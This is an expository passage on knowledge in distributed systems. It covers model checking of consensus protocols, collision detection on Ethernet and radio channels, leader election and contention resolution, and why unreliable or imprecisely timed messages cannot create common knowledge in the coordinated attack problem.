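MCK can now find the tests itself. The user writes a program with blanks and states which knowledge test belongs in each, and MCK computes an ordinary test to fill each blank. Huang and van der Meyden (2013) added this feature, called *synthesis*, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*. It works for participants with perfect recall and for participants that remember only the time and what they currently observe. *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) still uses the older method of guessing the tests, for protocols that decide whether all parts of a distributed transaction should take effect.

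Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, applied model checking and synthesis to published protocols in which participants must agree on a value even though some of them may fail. One of these is FloodSet, in which every participant repeatedly broadcasts all the values it has seen. If up to t participants may crash, the textbook version decides after t + 1 rounds. Model checking with MCK showed that participants sometimes know enough to decide earlier. With three participants, of which two may crash, they can decide after two rounds instead of three. Synthesis produced the improved stopping rule automatically in all the cases that MCK could handle, and the researchers later proved it for any number of participants.

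They also tested a variant in which each participant counts the messages it received in the latest round. If it received only its own message, it knows that all the others have crashed and can decide immediately.

MCK can still handle only small cases. For FloodSet with five participants and at most two crashes, model checking took 35 seconds and synthesis took 2 minutes 42 seconds. With up to three crashes, model checking took 42 seconds, but synthesis did not finish within the ten-minute limit. With six participants, synthesis never finished in time, and model checking finished only when at most one participant could crash. For the variant that counts messages, even model checking timed out at five participants. In earlier trials, many of the computations that timed out had run for as long as two days without finishing.

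Alpturer and colleagues explain that n participants exchange n(n − 1) messages per round, but the data structure MCK uses to represent sets of situations tends to work with only 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables. A different technique works much better for properties that do not mention knowledge. It took about two minutes to check that a more complicated protocol for five participants meets its basic requirements, but it cannot handle the test for common knowledge that these protocols need. The researchers therefore recommend using synthesis on the smallest cases to form a hypothesis, model checking it on slightly larger ones, and then proving it by hand.

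These experiments also used the weaker kind of memory, where a participant remembers only the time and its current observation. Knowledge is harder to check with perfect recall. According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), the worst-case complexity is then "non-elementary", meaning that it grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. This is because the checker has to track the set of situations a participant considers possible, and nested knowledge requires sets of such sets.

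*Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every finite system and every threshold, whether a participant with perfect recall can ever assign a fact a probability above the threshold. This result concerns systems that may run forever. But the two-phase protocol stops after 2n rounds, so one can always calculate the probability that a slot is free by counting cases.

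## Who learns of a collision on Ethernet and radio channels?

Both transmission rules depend on what a sender can observe on Chaum's channel, which is the same public record that everyone else sees. Other shared channels reveal more to their participants, or much less. A sender on an Ethernet cable detects a collision while it is still sending, whereas a sender on a radio channel may never find out.

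The engineers who design these channels rarely use epistemic logic, so any claim about what a participant "knows" on an Ethernet or Wi-Fi network is an interpretation. It applies the definition of individual knowledge to the engineers' descriptions of what each participant can observe.

### Ethernet: listening while sending

Classic Ethernet joins all participants to a single cable. In *Ethernet*, Metcalfe and Boggs (1976) describe the first version, which ran at 3 million bits per second and connected about 100 computers along a kilometre of cable. Before sending a *frame* (a packet of data with addresses and a checksum), a participant waits until the cable is quiet. While it sends, it compares each bit on the cable with the bit it is putting there. If they differ, another participant is sending too.

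Collisions happen because signals take time to travel. Suppose A and B are at opposite ends of the cable and a signal takes time τ to get from one to the other:

| Time since A began | Event | Who knows of the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Just before τ | B still hears nothing and begins to send | Nobody |
| τ | A's signal reaches B | B |
| Just before 2τ | B's signal reaches A | A and B |

If A's frame had ended earlier, A would have stopped comparing bits and could not have distinguished this run from one in which B stayed silent. A sender can therefore know that its frame did not collide only if it is still sending when a full round trip, 2τ, has passed.

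This is why Ethernet has a minimum frame length. At 10 million bits per second, the minimum is 512 bits, which take 51.2 microseconds to send, and a participant with less data to send has to pad its frame. The standard allows at most 2.5 kilometres of cable, over which a round trip takes some 20 to 25 microseconds. The rest of the 51.2 microseconds covers delays from repeaters and other electronics, plus a margin. At 100 million bits per second, the same 512 bits take only 5.12 microseconds, so the network has to be much smaller.

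If no other participant has begun sending by time τ, none will, because by then they all hear A's signal and wait. Metcalfe and Boggs say that A has then *acquired* the cable. A is safe from collisions from then on but cannot know it until 2τ, because a signal that another participant began sending just before τ could take until then to reach A.

Even then A knows only that there was no collision. Noise may have damaged the frame, or the receiver may have been switched off. Metcalfe and Boggs deliberately promise delivery only with high probability.

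Detecting a collision early saves a lot of time. In one model of a busy cable, Q participants are waiting and each transmits with probability 1/Q at every attempt. The probability that exactly one transmits is (1 − 1/Q)^(Q−1), the same as the probability that a message gets through under the speculative rule when everyone wants to send. For large Q this is about 37%, so most attempts fail. But an attempt takes only 16 microseconds, while a frame of 4,096 bits takes 1,365. With 256 participants waiting, the cable therefore carries good frames 98% of the time. If every failed attempt lasted as long as a whole frame, the figure would be 37%.

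### The jam signal

In the example, B detects the collision almost as soon as it begins to send. If B stopped immediately, only a few of its bits would travel back along the cable, and A might fail to detect them. Metcalfe and Boggs describe this danger for the last sender that the interference reaches. The other senders have already stopped one after another, and the last sender's own frame may look intact to it. The frame would still arrive damaged, because the signals travel different distances to the receiver and overlap differently there.

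A participant that notices a collision therefore jams the cable briefly before it stops sending. Metcalfe and Boggs call this "collision consensus enforcement". In 10-megabit Ethernet the jam lasts 32 bits, and the 512-bit minimum frame size allows for it. In the terms of epistemic logic, jamming changes "someone knows of the collision" to "every sender knows of the collision", although the senders do not all learn of it at the same moment.

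A signal like Ethernet's jam would be useful in Chaum's protocol too, since one sender in a three-way collision may miss the collision while the other two notice it. Suppose we add an alarm round in which everyone who has noticed a collision contributes a 1. Two 1s cancel in an exclusive-or, whereas two jams on a cable still make noise. With one-bit messages, the number of participants who notice a collision is always even, so the alarm would never sound.

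It would work better if everyone who has noticed a collision contributed a random bit in each of k alarm rounds. The results would then all be 0 with probability only 2^−k, and a single 1 would make it common knowledge that there had been a collision. A collision of three identical messages would still go undetected.

### Where participants still share a cable

Most Ethernet networks no longer have collisions. Each computer has its own link to a switch, with separate paths for the two directions, so no two devices transmit on the same path.

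Shared cables are still used in cars and industrial equipment, where 10BASE-T1S, a 10-megabit version of Ethernet, connects several devices to one pair of wires. A 2017 draft of its specification by the engineering association IEEE includes an optional turn-taking scheme, called PLCA, meant to raise throughput and limit delays. Intrepid Control Systems' *Multi-Drop Physical Layer Collision Avoidance (PLCA)* explains that every device has a number, starting at 0. Device 0 sends a signal called a beacon, and then each device gets one opportunity to transmit.

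A device with nothing to send lets its opportunity pass, which takes 3.2 microseconds by default, according to Microchip's *Physical Layer Collision Avoidance (PLCA)*. Every device hears the same beacon and frames and keeps the same count, so whose turn it is can be common knowledge even though no device announces it. In a later IEEE draft, only device 0 uses the number of devices, to decide when to send the next beacon, so the others don't need to know it.

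The count depends on every device using the same timer setting, and Microchip warns that a wrong setting may cause collisions. Suppose device 4 allows 2.4 microseconds per opportunity while the others allow 3.2. If devices 0 to 2 stay silent, device 3's turn starts 3 × 3.2 = 9.6 microseconds after the beacon. Device 4's timer also starts its turn at 4 × 2.4 = 9.6 microseconds, so both may transmit at once.

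According to Microchip's *Physical Layer Collision Avoidance (PLCA) Diagnostics*, a device that loses the beacon altogether goes on counting opportunities up to 255, waits another 13 milliseconds, and then falls back on listening for collisions, as in classic Ethernet. When it hears a beacon again, it returns to taking turns. An amendment that the IEEE has drafted to its 2022 standard would let a shared Ethernet cable also supply several devices with power.

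### Radio: a collision that the senders cannot hear

Comparing bits does not work on an ordinary radio channel, because a radio's own signal drowns out all others while it is sending. Even a sender that could listen while sending might not hear a collision. Suppose B is within range of both A and C, but A and C are out of each other's range. Each finds the channel quiet and sends to B, where the two signals overlap. A and C are *hidden terminals* to each other. *MACAW* (Bharghavan, Demers and colleagues, 1994), which presents a wireless network design, explains that the contention that matters is at the receiver, so a sender cannot tell whether it is safe to send by listening at its own location.

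Perhaps nobody knows about such a collision. B receives a garbled signal, but noise could also have garbled it. A and C each remember only that they were sending. If the three know who is in range of whom, someone with both A's and C's memories could work out that their frames had collided. The collision is then distributed knowledge (D), although none of the three knows about it (not S).

Wi-Fi uses acknowledgements to tell a sender that its frame got through. When a frame from A arrives intact, B acknowledges it, and A then knows that B has the frame and that no collision destroyed it. If no acknowledgement comes, there are at least three possible causes: a collision, noise, or the loss of the acknowledgement after the frame arrived. A can't tell which it was and sends the frame again. According to the survey *Wi-Fi* (2025), current devices retransmit after both channel errors and collisions.

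B, meanwhile, knows that it has the frame but not whether A knows. It can find out when A moves on to a new frame instead of repeating the old one. Metcalfe and Boggs built a longer exchange into their protocol for sending files:

1. The sender announces the end of the file.
2. The receiver confirms this. When the confirmation arrives, the sender knows that the receiver has the file.
3. The sender echoes the confirmation and leaves. If the echo arrives, the receiver knows that the sender knows.

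The receiver waits about ten seconds for the echo. If none comes, it ends the exchange anyway, since it has the file. The aim was to make it "practically certain" that the two sides agree. More confirmations would add levels of knowledge but would never produce common knowledge.

Newport (2006) points out in *Consensus and Collision Detectors in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* that acknowledgements are of little use when a sender doesn't know who its receivers are. He cites measurements in which networks of small wireless devices lost 20% to 50% of their messages, even with light traffic and elaborate precautions against collisions. Those measurements are over twenty years old, so they are weak evidence of the loss rates of today's equipment.

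### Warning the bystanders

Acknowledgements come too late to prevent a collision. Wi-Fi can also reserve the channel in advance, with two short frames called *request to send* and *clear to send*:

1. A asks B for permission to send and states how long it will take.
2. B agrees and repeats the duration.
3. C hears B's answer and stays silent for that long.
4. A sends its frame.

C has never heard A, but it learns all it needs to know from B's answer, namely that B expects a frame and that a signal from C would probably ruin that frame. A participant near A that hears the request but no answer cannot tell whether B answered from out of range or did not answer.

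After step 2, A knows that B heard the request. It does not know that C heard the answer, because C may have been sending at the time or another participant may have interfered. A therefore transmits without *knowing* that its frame is safe, much as under the speculative rule. Requests can also collide, but they are short, so a collision wastes less time. Chaum's reservation phase saves time in the same way, but everyone sees its results, whereas only participants near B hear B's answer.

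Reservation works worse when antennas are directional, because a bystander may be outside the beam that carries the reply. *Cross-link RTS/CTS for MLO mm-Wave WLANs* (2025) shows that directional reservation frames cannot remove all hidden terminals from millimetre-wave (very high-frequency) Wi-Fi. It proposes exchanging the frames on a lower-frequency link instead, with the receiver checking the millimetre-wave channel before it replies.

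Current Wi-Fi still relies mainly on avoiding collisions. A device with data to send counts down a random number of time steps, pausing whenever it hears another device, and sends when it reaches zero. Two devices can still reach zero together and collide. Biswas and Young (2026), in *Dynamic Wakeup under Costly Collisions*, note that received signal strength gives Wi-Fi devices a weak, error-prone form of collision detection. The next version, Wi-Fi 8, was still in draft in 2026. *A Tutorial on IEEE 802.11bn Multi-AP Coordination for Wi-Fi 8* (2026) covers one of its new features, coordination between neighbouring access points, the devices that connect a Wi-Fi network to the rest of the world.

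### Schedules that need no detection

Participants can also divide up time in advance. If participant i sends only in slot i of each cycle, no run that follows the rules contains a collision. A fact that is true in every run is common knowledge from the start, so nobody has to observe the channel to learn it.

The clocks do not have to agree exactly. Suppose the gap between slots is 100 microseconds, and each clock gains or loses at most 20 microseconds per second. Two clocks can then drift apart by up to 40 microseconds per second. If all participants reset their clocks at the same moment every two seconds, the clocks are never more than 80 microseconds apart, which is less than the gap. (This ignores signal travel time.) As long as these limits hold in every run, collision freedom is common knowledge, even though no participant knows exactly what the others' clocks show.

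Suppose a participant can miss a reset. In some runs, its clock drifts so far that it sends during someone else's slot. Even a participant that has made every reset cannot rule this out, so it no longer knows that its own slot is free, including in runs where no clock has drifted too far. Collision freedom becomes common knowledge again if whoever misses a reset must stay silent until the next one. Participants can follow this rule because they can tell when they have missed a reset.

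Newport objects to schedules on practical grounds, because they have a heavy fixed overhead, require participants to know who is in the network and who is near whom, and do not scale. A slot is also wasted when its owner has nothing to send. PLCA wastes less time because a silent turn is short. If seven devices have nothing to send, the eighth waits 22.4 microseconds for them, whereas seven slots long enough for the largest standard Ethernet frame would take over eight milliseconds.

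### Four models of collision detection

Theorists study how much it matters who can detect a collision. *Exponential Separations in the Energy Complexity of Leader Election* (Chang, Kopelowitz and colleagues, 2016) compares four models of collision detection (CD). In each round, a participant transmits, listens or sleeps.

| Model | What a sender learns | What a listener can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
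| Strong-CD | Whether it was alone | Silence, a message, a collision |
| Sender-CD | Whether it was alone | A message or no message |
| Receiver-CD | Nothing | Silence, a message, a collision |
| No-CD | Nothing | A message or no message |

Classic Ethernet resembles Strong-CD, while a radio without acknowledgements is closer to No-CD. Chaum's channel fits none of the four models, because three senders can look exactly like one.

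They study *leader election*, in which exactly one participant must become the leader and all the others must know that they are not the leader. They measure energy, the number of rounds in which a participant is awake. The unknown number of participants is n, and the number of possible identifiers is N. All bounds leave out constant factors.

| | No-CD | Receiver-CD | Sender-CD | Strong-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
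| Random choices, no identifiers | log* n | log(log* n) | log* n | log(log* n) |
| Fixed rules, unique identifiers | log N | log N | log log N | log log N |

The function log* n is the number of times one has to take the logarithm, starting from n, before the result is at most 1. It is only 5 for n = 2^65536, so the differences in the first row matter little in practice. The differences in the second row are larger. With 48-bit identifiers, log N is 48 and log log N is about 5.6.

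It matters only whether listeners can detect collisions if the protocol uses random choices, and only whether senders can if it follows fixed rules. Two participants are enough to show why the second result holds.

In No-CD and Receiver-CD, neither of two participants learns anything useful until one transmits while the other listens, so each participant's identifier fixes its whole plan in advance. A string of t bits can represent a plan for t rounds, with 0 for "transmit", 1 for "listen" and either bit for "sleep", so a plan with E waking rounds matches 2^(t−E) strings. No string can match the plans of two identifiers, because in some round one of them must transmit while the other listens. There are only 2^t strings, so the sum of 2^−E over all N identifiers is at most 1. At least one participant must therefore be awake for log N rounds or more.

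If senders can detect collisions, both participants learn of a collision whenever they transmit together, and each can choose its next step accordingly. A plan can therefore branch, with up to 2^E − 1 waking points if any one path has E waking rounds, and the same argument gives a bound of only log log N.

Elections are also faster when listeners can detect collisions. *The Energy Complexity of Las Vegas Leader Election* (Chang and Jiang, 2022) reports from earlier work that if participants choose at random and don't know n, an election takes an expected log log n rounds in Receiver-CD but log n in No-CD. For a million participants, that is roughly 4 rounds against 20, up to constant factors. In Receiver-CD, a collision means that too many participants are transmitting and silence means that too few are, so listeners can search for the right transmission probability by repeatedly halving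 the range. In No-CD, they cannot tell a collision from silence and have to try one probability after another.

### A failure and a victory that nobody notices

Chang and Jiang describe a protocol in which every participant transmits with probability 1/2 for a while, then with probability 1/4 for somewhat longer, then 1/8, and so on. The election succeeds as soon as exactly one participant transmits. With n participants, this almost always happens by the time the probability falls to about 1/n. If it does not, the protocol will probably run forever, because hardly anyone transmits after that.

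No participant can tell that the election has failed, so they do not know when to start again. How long to wait depends on n, which they do not know, and in No-CD they learn nothing about n until a message gets through. Chang and Jiang prove that, because of this ignorance, a No-CD protocol that is sure to succeed within a finite expected time needs energy of order log log n, compared with log* n if a small chance of failure is acceptable. If senders can detect collisions, log log log n is enough, though the protocol takes slightly longer to run.

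A participant can also win without knowing it. *Quasi-Optimal Leader Election Algorithms in Radio Networks with Log-logarithmic Awake Time Slots* (Lavault, Marckert and Ravelomanana, 2003) considers radios that cannot send and listen at the same time. A participant that transmits alone wins, but only those listening know this, because the sender can't distinguish it from a collision. A lone sender among three participants in Chaum's protocol is in the same position.

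Their solution is to let a witness tell the winner:

1. Each participant that is awake either transmits or listens, with equal probability. If exactly one transmits, anyone who hears it becomes a witness.
2. At the end of a series of such attempts, the witnesses repeat what they heard while the earlier senders listen. If there is only one witness, the winner learns that it has won.
3. Everyone wakes up and listens, and the winner announces itself.

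After the first step a witness knows that somebody transmitted alone, and after the second the winner knows it too. The third step makes the result common knowledge, because the rules guarantee that everyone is listening and that a lone message always arrives. Lavault and colleagues estimate that relying on witnesses keeps a participant awake only about a quarter longer than when senders can hear themselves.

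### Agreement with imperfect detectors

These models all assume that a lone message reaches every listener and that a collision destroys all the messages involved. Newport considers this unrealistic. When A and B transmit at the same time, C may receive A's message and D may receive B's, because a receiver often picks up the stronger signal. C and D then have no reason to suspect a collision.

Chockler, Demirbas and colleagues (2005), in an earlier conference paper with the same title as Newport's thesis, ask what participants need to reach *consensus* on such a channel. Each participant starts with a value from a set V, and all those that do not crash must agree on one of these starting values. No participant knows how many there are, and in any round a participant may lose any of the messages. Each has a *collision detector*, which warns it that it may have missed messages but does not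 tell it how many or from whom.

A detector is *complete* if it gives a warning whenever the participant has lost a message. Two weaker versions are sure to warn only if it has lost at least half of the messages, or all of them. A detector is *accurate* if it never gives a false alarm, and *eventually accurate* if false alarms stop at some point that nobody can identify. The table shows how many rounds consensus takes, up to constant factors:

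| The detector is sure to warn of | False alarms | If a few senders can eventually get through to everyone | If no message is ever sure to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss, or the loss of at least half | Never | Constant | log \|V\| |
| The loss of everything | Never | log \|V\| | log \|V\| |
| Any loss, or the loss of at least half | For a while | Constant | Impossible |
| The loss of everything | For a while | log \|V\| | Impossible |

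In the third column, the count starts when the channel has settled down, a separate mechanism has reduced the number of senders, and any false alarms have stopped. Without a detector, consensus is impossible even if a single leader eventually emerges and can reach everyone, because, as Newport explains, nobody can tell when this has happened.

The fastest protocol alternates between two kinds of round. In the first, some participants propose values, and each participant that receives no warning adopts the smallest value it receives. In the second, a participant sends a veto if it received a warning or more than one value in the first. A participant that received a single value decides on it if it then receives neither a veto nor a warning. Once conditions are good, the protocol takes at most five rounds.

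The induction rule for common knowledge applies to the veto round, although Chockler and colleagues do not describe the round in terms of knowledge. Suppose the detectors give no false alarms and at least warn a participant when it loses every message. If nobody sends a veto, everyone hears silence. Whoever hears silence knows that nobody sent a veto, since otherwise it would have received either a veto or a warning. So whenever nobody sends a veto, every participant still running knows this, and it is therefore common knowledge among them. This no longer follows if false alarms are possible. A participant that hears silence still knows that there was no veto, but another may have had a false alarm and so not know that there was none. The protocol remains safe because the participant with the false alarm does not decide yet.

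Silence is enough for the veto round but not for the proposals, because there a participant also needs to know that nobody proposed a different value. Suppose the detector warns every participant that loses half or more of the messages. Any two participants that get no warning have each received more than half of the messages, so they have at least one message in common. If each has received only one value, they have both received the same one.

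This argument fails if a participant can lose exactly half of the messages without a warning. Two groups of equal size might then each hear only their own members and never notice the other group. They can discover each other only in a round where one group transmits and the other is silent. Participants without identifiers behave identically if they start with the same value, so only a difference in values can produce such a round. In k rounds there are only 2^k patterns of transmitting and staying silent. If the number of possible values, |V|, is larger than 2^k, two values share a pattern, and the groups that hold them could settle on different values. Ruling this out takes at least log₂ |V| rounds.

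For these weaker detectors, Chockler and colleagues have the participants signal their values one bit per round. Participants whose bit is 1 transmit, and those whose bit is 0 listen and object if they hear anything. With 256 possible values, this takes up to 20 rounds, compared with five for the faster protocol.

If no message is guaranteed to arrive and false alarms are possible, participants cannot even do this. Two groups may lose all of each other's messages and get a warning in every round. Neither group can then rule out that the other has crashed and all the warnings are false.

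Real detectors seem able to meet the weaker requirements. In early experiments that Newport reports, simple detectors recognised in every round when all messages were lost, and met the majority requirement in over 90% of rounds. The consensus protocol ran only in simulation, where increasing the number of participants to 100 hardly increased the number of rounds.

### Clocks instead of feedback

Work on *contention resolution*, where every participant must get one message through, suggests that what participants share in advance can matter more than what they observe. *Contention Resolution, With and Without a Global Clock* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers n participants that start at different times and learn only of their own success. If they all read the same clock, each can get its message through in slightly more than n log log n steps, whereas if each counts only from its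 own start, the delay is at least n log n/(log log n)² (both up to constant factors).

In *Contention Resolution Against an Adversarial Scheduler*, Bender, Kundu and colleagues (2026) let an adversary decide which participants are awake in each step. A protocol's efficiency is the number of participants divided by the expected number of steps needed. With a shared clock and a shared string of random bits, participants can achieve an efficiency of order 1/log n without any feedback about collisions. In each step they use the shared bits to guess roughly how many of them are awake, and each transmits with a probability suited to that guess. If the guess is within a factor of two of the true number, somebody gets through with probability at least 1/32, and there are only about log n guesses to choose from.

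Knowing everything about past steps would not improve this order of efficiency, because the adversary can change who is awake. But without the clock and the shared bits, which Bender and colleagues call "implicit shared state", efficiency falls to at most about (log n)/n, even if everyone awake can detect collisions. The guess for a given step is common knowledge among those awake, although none of them knows whether it is right.

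Biswas and Young study channels where a collision wastes much more than one step. They stress that this time is lost whether or not anyone can detect the collision, since a Wi-Fi channel stays blocked while frames collide even if no device notices. Participants in their protocol only need to get one message through. They begin with a very low probability of transmitting and raise it gradually. If a collision wastes C steps and C is large enough, the expected time lost to collisions is of order √C, and the expected wait is only slightly longer. No protocol of the same type can keep both below √C/2. The protocol is a compromise between the conservative and speculative rules, for participants that cannot find out whether they have collided.

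The channels differ both in who can observe a collision and in how the others find out:

| Channel | Who can observe a collision | Who may miss it | How knowledge spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaum's two-phase protocol | A requester that sees a 0 or gets back the wrong message | A sender that gets its own message back; anyone who did not request the slot | Everyone sees the public record, but nobody announces what they infer from it |
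| Classic Ethernet | Every sender whose frame outlasts the round trip | A sender whose frame is too short | Whoever notices a collision jams the cable |
| 10BASE-T1S with turn-taking | The same as on classic Ethernet | The same, though collisions should not occur | A beacon and a shared count show whose turn it is |
| Radio with acknowledgements | At most the receiver, which may mistake it for noise | The senders | An acknowledgement confirms success; its absence has several explanations |
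| Radio with reservation frames | The same as with acknowledgements | The senders, and bystanders that did not hear the receiver's answer | The receiver's answer warns its neighbours in advance |
| Radio with collision detectors | A listener that loses enough messages | A listener that loses too few | Vetoes, and silence when there are none |
| Fixed schedule | Nobody needs to | Everyone, if the clocks disagree too much | The rules make collision freedom common knowledge from the start |

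## Which joint actions need common knowledge, and can a network provide it?

On all of these channels, each sender decides for itself whether to transmit, so it needs only individual knowledge. Joint actions can require more. By the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, if a fact must be true whenever a participant acts, the participant must know that fact when it acts. One participant's action can be a condition for another's, so the principle also applies to coordination. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* derives two consequences from this.

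If participants must act in a fixed order, the later ones need nested knowledge. Suppose participant 1 must print the largest of everyone's starting values, and participant 4 may print it only after participant 1 has. Participant 1 must know the largest value, and participant 4 must know that participant 1 knows it. If participants must act at the same moment, any fact that has to be true when they act must be common knowledge among them.

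| Action | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Back off because of a collision in one's own slot | Knowing that the slot has a collision |
| Stop repeating a message | Knowing that every other participant knows the message |
| Act only after another participant has acted | Knowing that the other participant knew whatever its own action required |
| Act at the same moment as the others or not at all | Common knowledge of whatever the action requires |

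Chaum's original sketch of the two-phase protocol includes a joint action of the last kind. A slot with reservation result 0 takes no time in the transmission phase. If the results are 0, 1, 1 and messages are one bit long, the first transmission round belongs to slot 2 and the second to slot 3. Everyone has to match rounds to slots in the same way, which requires common knowledge of which slot's turn it is.

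### Coordinated attack

The standard example of such an action is a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. If both attack at the same time, they win, but if only one attacks, it loses. The generals, A and B, have no plan yet and can communicate only by messenger. A messenger normally needs an hour to cross the valley but may get lost or captured. On this night, every messenger gets through. How long will it take the generals to coordinate an attack?

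Halpern and Moses prove that the two generals can never coordinate an attack. They assume that each general follows fixed rules, so that his local state (including the time on his clock) determines what messages he sends and whether he attacks. They also assume that neither general attacks if no message arrives. A protocol is correct if, in every run, either both generals attack or neither does.

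The proof begins by showing that whenever both generals attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are both attacking:

1. Let p be "both generals are attacking", and take any situation in which p is true.
2. General A's local state determines that he attacks, so he also attacks in every situation that he cannot distinguish from this one.
3. Since the protocol is correct, B attacks in all of those situations too. So p is true in all of them, which means that A knows p. By the same argument, B knows p.
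4. Therefore p implies E p in every situation, and by the induction rule, p implies C p.

These steps don't mention messengers or the valley. They apply to any action that several participants must take together or not at all.

### Removing the last message

The rest of the proof concerns what messages can achieve. Halpern and Moses say that communication is *not guaranteed* if two conditions hold. First, at any time, it is possible that no more messages will arrive. Second, a participant that has received nothing since a certain moment cannot rule out that nobody else has received anything since then either. Their Theorem 5 is about systems of this kind:

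> If communication is not guaranteed, a fact is common knowledge at time t exactly when it would also be common knowledge at time t if no message had arrived. (The starting conditions and clock readings must be the same in both cases.)

The proof removes messages one at a time. It uses the fact that if a participant cannot distinguish two situations, the same things are common knowledge in both. Suppose five messages have arrived by time t, and B received the last one. A has received nothing since, so A cannot distinguish this run from one in which the message to B got lost. In that run, B may have acted differently afterwards and sent new messages, but those could have got lost too. So the same facts are common knowledge in a run where at most four messages have arrived by time t. Repeating the argument removes the remaining messages one by one until none are left.

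In the diagram of dots and labelled lines, each message adds at most one step to a chain that always ends in the run without messages. Neither general attacks in that run, so it is not common knowledge there that they are attacking. By Theorem 5, it is not common knowledge in any other run either. The generals can attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking, so they never attack, even if every messenger gets through.

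Facts can still become common knowledge without messages. If both generals can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. They could therefore attack at dawn if their rules had required it from the start, but they cannot use unreliable messengers to agree on a plan.

### Why no number of confirmations is enough

Let q be the fact that A wants to attack at dawn. A sends a message saying so, B confirms it, A confirms the confirmation, and so on. Every delivery adds a level of knowledge:

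| Messages that have arrived | Highest level reached | Who knows that they have reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E q | B |
| 2 | E² q | A |
| 3 | E³ q | B |
| 4 | E⁴ q | A |

Only the general who received the latest message knows that it arrived. Suppose the generals decide that three levels are enough, and each attacks if he knows E³ q. If exactly three messages arrive, B knows E³ q and attacks. A doesn't know whether his last message got through, so he doesn't attack, and B loses the battle alone. If a fourth message arrives, both generals know E³ q and the attack succeeds, but a correct protocol has to work in every run. Requiring 100 levels would only move the failure to the runs in which exactly 100 messages arrive.

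In the muddy children puzzle, by contrast, a finite level of knowledge is always enough, since k muddy children need only E^k m. This is not true of every action for which common knowledge suffices, though Halpern and Moses note that people often suggest it must be. In coordinated attack, the generals can reach any finite level of knowledge about A's wishes, but none of these levels lets them attack safely.

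### Messages that always arrive

Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if messages can take arbitrarily long. At any given moment, A cannot rule out that B's last message is still on its way. The proof of Theorem 5 uses only the second of the two conditions. That condition also holds here, so the same proof shows that messages cannot create common knowledge when delivery times have no upper limit (Theorem 7). Computer scientists often call systems without such a limit *asynchronous*.

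Even with a limit on delivery time, common knowledge can be impossible to attain. In an example from Halpern and Moses, two processors called R2 and D2 share a link on which every message arrives either immediately or exactly ε seconds later, and this is common knowledge. At time 0, R2 sends D2 a message m that does not mention the time, and m arrives at time ε.

- At time ε, D2 knows that R2 has sent m. R2 has waited long enough to be sure that D2 has received it.
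- D2 does not yet know that R2 is sure. As far as D2 can tell, m arrived immediately, in which case R2 sent it at time ε and has to wait until 2ε to be sure.
- At time 2ε, D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has m. R2 now knows this too, since it knows that m arrived by time ε at the latest.

Every further "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. If ε is a microsecond, they have a million of these levels after one second, but they never reach common knowledge. The following chain of runs shows why:

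| R2 sends m at | D2 receives m at | Who cannot distinguish this run from the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual run) | ε | D2 |
| ε | ε | R2 |
| ε | 2ε | D2 |
| 2ε | 2ε | R2 |
| 2ε | 3ε | D2 |

The chain continues in the same way. At any given time, it leads to a run in which R2 has not yet sent m, so it is not common knowledge that R2 has sent m.

Uncertainty about the delay, rather than the delay itself, prevents common knowledge. If messages always took exactly ε seconds, it would become common knowledge at time ε that R2 had sent m. The same would happen if R2 and D2 shared a clock and the message were marked "sent at time 0", because D2 would have received it by time ε in every run in which R2 sends it.

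A shared clock does not help if the message leaves out its sending time, because D2 reads the same arrival time in the two runs it cannot tell apart. But a shared clock and a deadline would be enough. Suppose the rules require R2 to send m by noon or not at all. If R2 sends m, then ε seconds after noon both R2 and D2 know that m was sent, whatever the exact sending time, and by the induction rule this is common knowledge. Protocols that run in rounds use deadlines this way, with everyone sending at the start of a round and every message arriving before the round ends.

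### Common knowledge arrives for everyone at once

In each of these solutions, something changes for R2 and D2 at the same moment. Halpern and Moses show that this is unavoidable. When a fact becomes common knowledge in a group, every member's local state must change simultaneously. If one member's state stayed the same, that member could not distinguish the situation before from the situation after, so the fact would already have been common knowledge.

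Perfect simultaneity is hard to guarantee in real systems. Halpern and Moses say that a system has *temporal imprecision* if any one participant could have run slightly later than it did without anyone noticing. Small uncertainties about when each participant starts and how long each message takes are enough to cause this. If participant 1 and its clock start δ seconds later, messages to it take δ seconds longer, and messages from it take δ seconds less, then the others observe the same things at the same times.

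Such a shift lets us construct a chain that goes backwards in time:

1. At time t, participant 2 cannot distinguish the actual run from one in which participant 1 is δ seconds behind.
2. In the delayed run, participant 1 has the same local state at time t as it had in the actual run at time t − δ. It cannot distinguish these two situations.

The two steps lead from time t in the actual run to time t − δ in the same run, and repeating them eventually leads back to time 0. If δ is a nanosecond, going back one second takes two billion steps, but common knowledge requires the fact to be true at the end of every finite chain, however long. This gives Theorem 8, which states that in a system with temporal imprecision, a fact is common knowledge at time t exactly when it was common knowledge at time 0.

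Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical distributed systems cannot attain common knowledge. Neither can people, since the muddy children do not all take in their father's announcement at exactly the same instant. To avoid this result, one has to make assumptions about both delivery and timing:

| Delivery | Timing | Can a message create common knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| May fail | Any, even with a perfect shared clock | No (Theorem 5) |
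| Certain, but with no time limit | Any, even with a perfect shared clock | No (Theorem 7) |
| Certain within a known limit | Start times and delays slightly uncertain, no shared clock | No (Theorem 8) |
| Certain within a known limit | Shared clock, and the message states when it was sent | Yes, when the limit expires |
| Certain after an exactly known delay | Everyone can tell when the delay has passed | Yes, on arrival |
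| Certain within each round | All participants change rounds together | Yes, at the end of the round |

A shared clock therefore avoids Theorem 8 but not Theorems 5 and 7, which compare runs with the same clock readings.

### Why the two-phase protocol can reach common knowledge

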